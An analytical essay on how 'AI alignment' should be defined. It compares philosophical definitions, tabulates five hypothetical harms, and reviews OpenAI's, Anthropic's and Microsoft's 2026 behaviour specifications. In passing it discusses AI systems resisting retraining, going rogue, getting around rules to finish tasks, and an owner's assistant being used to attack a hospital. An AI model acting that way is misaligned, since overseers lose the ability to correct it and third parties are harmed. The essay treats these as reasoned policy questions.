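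The philosopher Iason Gabriel and his colleagues describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI, its user, its developer and society. They consider an AI misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them over another. An assistant that helps its user stalk somebody favours the user over society, and one that keeps its user chatting all night to sell more subscriptions favours the developer over the user. Any useful assistant favours its user to some extent, so we need to know what each party is entitled to before we can apply the definition.

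Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, has used "AI alignment" to mean the whole task of developing advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. In this sense, alignment is a field of work, like public health, and only loosely a property of a particular AI system.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and defines full-stack alignment as aligning AI systems and the institutions around them, at the same time, with what people value. The paper points out that an AI can be perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it and still do damage if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. For example, a social media user may want meaningful connection with friends, but the platform measures this as daily active users, and investors see only quarterly revenue. A change that makes people scroll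 compulsively therefore looks like an improvement to the platform and its investors, but not to the user.

Edelman and colleagues partly blame the way engineers represent values. A record of people's choices shows that they kept scrolling but not why, so addiction looks the same as enjoyment. Written principles are too vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to "be helpful" could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include people's reasons and leave out things like fads and slogans.

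Researchers have already tried one such method. They asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and what they would pay attention to in choosing the words. Some people who at first wanted to tell her what the Bible says ended up caring about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive, but it is probably easier to agree on how a chatbot should talk to the girl than on who should lose their job. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

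Each of these definitions covers more than Christiano's, but not all of them include it. Neither an impact-aligned AI nor a law-following one can be perfectly intent-aligned with an operator who gives it harmful orders.

### Five harms and five definitions

Suppose every AI is perfectly intent-aligned with its operator and the five harms in the table happen anyway. The table gives my best reading of whether each harm would count as an alignment failure.

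| Harm | Intent alignment | Impact alignment | Gabriel's four parties | Yudkowsky's whole task | Full-stack alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: the owner has the assistant shut down a hospital | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domination: the owner could enter the neighbour's computer but never does | No | No | Arguably | Depends | Yes, if people value freedom from such power |
| The ten-firm trap: all ten replace their staff and all ten lose | No | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
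| Reaction: a hospital takes its records offline for fear of the assistant | No | No | No | Depends | Depends |
| Forced surveillance: a government watches everyone because anyone might have a copy | No | No | No | Depends | Depends |

Every entry in the intent alignment column is "no" because the table lists harms that perfect intent alignment would not prevent. Intent alignment would still prevent other harms, such as an AI turning on its operator, so the column doesn't show that it is worthless.

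Misuse is the only case that impact alignment clearly adds. The idle assistant does nothing to the neighbour, and in the last two cases the hospital and the government act, not the AI. The case of the ten firms is harder to classify. Each AI's work costs the other nine firms money, which somebody might well judge harmful, but people don't usually condemn a firm for saving on wages.

On Gabriel's account, the idle assistant is misaligned if it gives the owner an unfair amount of power over the neighbour, even though the owner doesn't use that power. A republican would say that the assistant does give the owner an unfair amount of power.

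The answer is often "depends" under the two broadest definitions because they require judging the outcome as a whole. If people would, on reflection, give up their privacy to be safe from attack, then a government that watches them is responding to their values. If they wouldn't, the same surveillance is a failure of full-stack alignment. Someone has to settle that political question before anyone can say whether the system is aligned.

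### Keeping the word narrow

Engineers can roughly test whether an AI does what its operator wants by asking the operator. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a country's institutions fit what its people value. A research team that aims for everything to go well may therefore never learn that it has failed, while a team that aims only to make an AI do what its operator wants can find out.

It also makes sense to divide the work. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the scope of their report because each risk tends to need its own solution, and many need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. They still think their work is relevant to these risks. If developers learn to align a model with any target they choose, a government can require models to meet standards that are too fuzzy to write as computer code, though someone other than the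 developers still has to choose those standards.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of getting an AI to respect certain constraints from the normative problem of deciding what those constraints should be. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or on written principles, addresses the technical problem but leaves open who should rate the answers or write the principles. The paper compares leaving this to moral experts with leaving it to everyone the AI affects.

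One argument for asking everyone relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is only 40 per cent, that falls to about 2 per cent. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters influence each other, that the theorem could also support relying on a panel of experts, and that moral questions may not have right answers. They find it more promising to argue that people shouldn't have to live under constraints they had no say in. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against an AI monopoly.

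Whatever the right procedure is, a company's alignment team doesn't have the authority to replace it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes a similar point about the company's own models. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't give its models that goal directly, partly because it would then have to decide what is morally right.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also defines the problem fairly narrowly. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), he says a solution means building superintelligent AI agents that don't go rogue and being able to get the main benefits from them. It doesn't require AIs that fully share human values, or a guarantee that people will stay in control forever. This makes the problem look more solvable, but a solution could still leave a lot undone. A dictator whose superintelligent AI never rebelled, and produced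 every medicine the dictator asked for, might well have solved the alignment problem in this sense.

*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing "alignment" with two words. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its owner intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" would mean choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. According to the proposal, nearly all technical work on alignment is work on aimability. The new words haven't caught on, but using them would make it harder to mistake progress on one problem for progress on both.

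### The danger of a narrow success

That kind of misunderstanding is the best reason to want a broader definition. An essay from the Edinburgh Futures Institute compares AI with cars. Engineers tested seatbelts on dummies modelled on an average man, and the cars protected women less well. The essay says women died at "vastly higher rates", which is probably too strong for recent models, since the gap has narrowed. The engineers had met their own standard, but it was a standard that didn't account for women. An AI company that tests only whether users get what they ask for could similarly overlook the neighbour, who isn't a user.

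Andrew Critch, who wrote the story about the production web, argued more generally in 2024 that no technical advance in AI safety or alignment is good for humanity in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and how. An AI that obeys its user can help that user build a more dangerous AI, for example by writing the code. Critch also argues that progress on alignment almost always speeds up AI development. As soon as a company learns to make a model do what people want, it can sell better products and give its own programmers better tools.

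In a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls a related problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy an AI that ignores instructions. But as alignment improves, the AI becomes useful long before it becomes trustworthy, and companies have a strong incentive to release it in the meantime. Krueger imagines a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average. The developer's own chance of dying, however, is only one in a million, a risk many people would take for far less money.

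Krueger's ditch is a problem for a company still trying to reach perfect alignment, but it is no objection to perfect alignment itself, because a perfectly aligned AI would already be past it. Critch's point about speed applies on both sides of the ditch, because a perfectly obedient AI would be easier to sell than a disobedient one. If the ten firms can't trust AI to do their staff's work, they won't replace the staff and so won't fall into the trap.

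None of this shows that "alignment" should have a broader meaning, and Critch doesn't ask for one. He warns that large alliances tend to form around words like "safety" and "alignment" because members can each take them to mean what they care about, and he wants people to keep the concepts apart. He would rather have researchers think about how companies and governments will use their work. One reader of his essay agreed that an AI could do what its user wants and still destroy the world, but would say that the AI had been successfully aligned and things went wrong anyway. The reader also thought that research on obedience could still be worth doing if disobedient AI is the larger danger.

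I find the reader's description clearer. A company that says "our model is aligned with the customer, and we haven't studied what customers do to other people" tells the public more than a company that claims to have met a broad definition of alignment.

### What the companies wrote in 2026

The leading AI companies don't aim for pure obedience. In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to do more than interpret the instructions they receive. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), minimising harm, honesty, supporting human agency, and care.

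According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A model that followed the Spec would refuse to shut down a hospital, no matter who asked. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow it.

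When an order is merely unwise, OpenAI wants the model to speak up and then let the person decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's example of an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision.

Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had moved its rule about controlling side effects from the level that only OpenAI can change to one that users can override. This may make little difference in practice, but it is a step away from impact alignment, because side effects often fall on people other than the user.

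Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January, puts more weight on character and judgement. Under it, Claude should be willing to refuse, as a soldier or an official might, to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This reasoning is close to that of the Forethought report on coups. To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether that power will remain subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

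This addresses concentrated power more directly than a rule against hacking does. But the constitution also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, and gives Anthropic's official processes the final say in disputes over that oversight. Claude may refuse to help with a coup, but it shouldn't sabotage an attempt to retrain it. A company determined to seize power could therefore train a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for accepting this risk, since a model that could resist retraining might also prevent people from correcting its mistakes.

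Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models in September. The draft focuses on keeping people in control and is meant to guide development from 2027. THE Journal (September 2026), in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, says that models would have to accept being shut down, and fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the draft also bans some actions outright and that Microsoft has asked for comments on it. Microsoft decides which suggested changes to accept.

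All three companies have gone beyond obedience to the user, and each has decided for itself how far to go. That helps the neighbour, because an assistant with these rules should refuse to empty the neighbour's bank account. But whoever can rewrite the rules could make the assistant do it, so some of the owner's unchecked power has only passed to the developer. Governments can regulate the developer, which is at least more visible than a private owner.

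The documents would also do little for the ten firms' staff. Replacing employees with AI is lawful and ordinary, and a model that refused to help with it would be very unpopular with business customers. OpenAI's value of care might lead a model to mention the staff, but probably not to refuse the work.

### Harms that no AI could prevent

One way to decide how broadly to define alignment is to ask whether an AI with the same abilities but different aims would have prevented the harm. It would in the misuse case, because it could refuse to attack the hospital. It would also free the neighbour from the owner if it refused every break-in and nobody could change its aims.

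Giving just one of the ten firms an AI with different aims wouldn't prevent the losses. If that AI refused to replace the staff while the other nine firms went ahead, its firm would only lose more. If all ten AIs refused, no firm would lose anything, but the AIs, or the people who trained them, would be setting employment policy for the whole town without a vote by its residents.

Changing the AI's aims helps even less when the harm comes from people's fear of it. A hospital that can't verify those aims may take its records offline, and a government might keep everyone under surveillance in case someone has modified a copy to stop refusing harmful requests. A convincing hoax could have the same effect without any AI existing. If we still call this a failure of alignment, we are describing the public's beliefs or the hospital's defences.

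Edelman and colleagues could accept that, because they set out to align institutions as well as machines. Their position would be consistent, but it would make alignment a property of society. An engineer who learned that a system was misaligned would then no longer know whether there was anything in the AI to fix.

Engineers already call the larger goal "safety". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a property that emerges from a whole system, including the people who use it, the people it affects and the institutions around it. On that view, nobody can make an AI safe by changing the model alone. A perfectly aligned AI could be part of a very unsafe system, and we can say so without broadening the definition of "aligned".

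The test has to hold the AI's abilities fixed. Otherwise any harm that depends on a capability would count as misalignment, since a weaker AI wouldn't have caused it, and a pocket calculator would count as better aligned than any AI assistant. But weakening an AI, or not building it, may still be the right response to such harm. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November). They want to preserve people's freedom and control over the future, and an AI that obeyed its operator perfectly could threaten both for everyone else.
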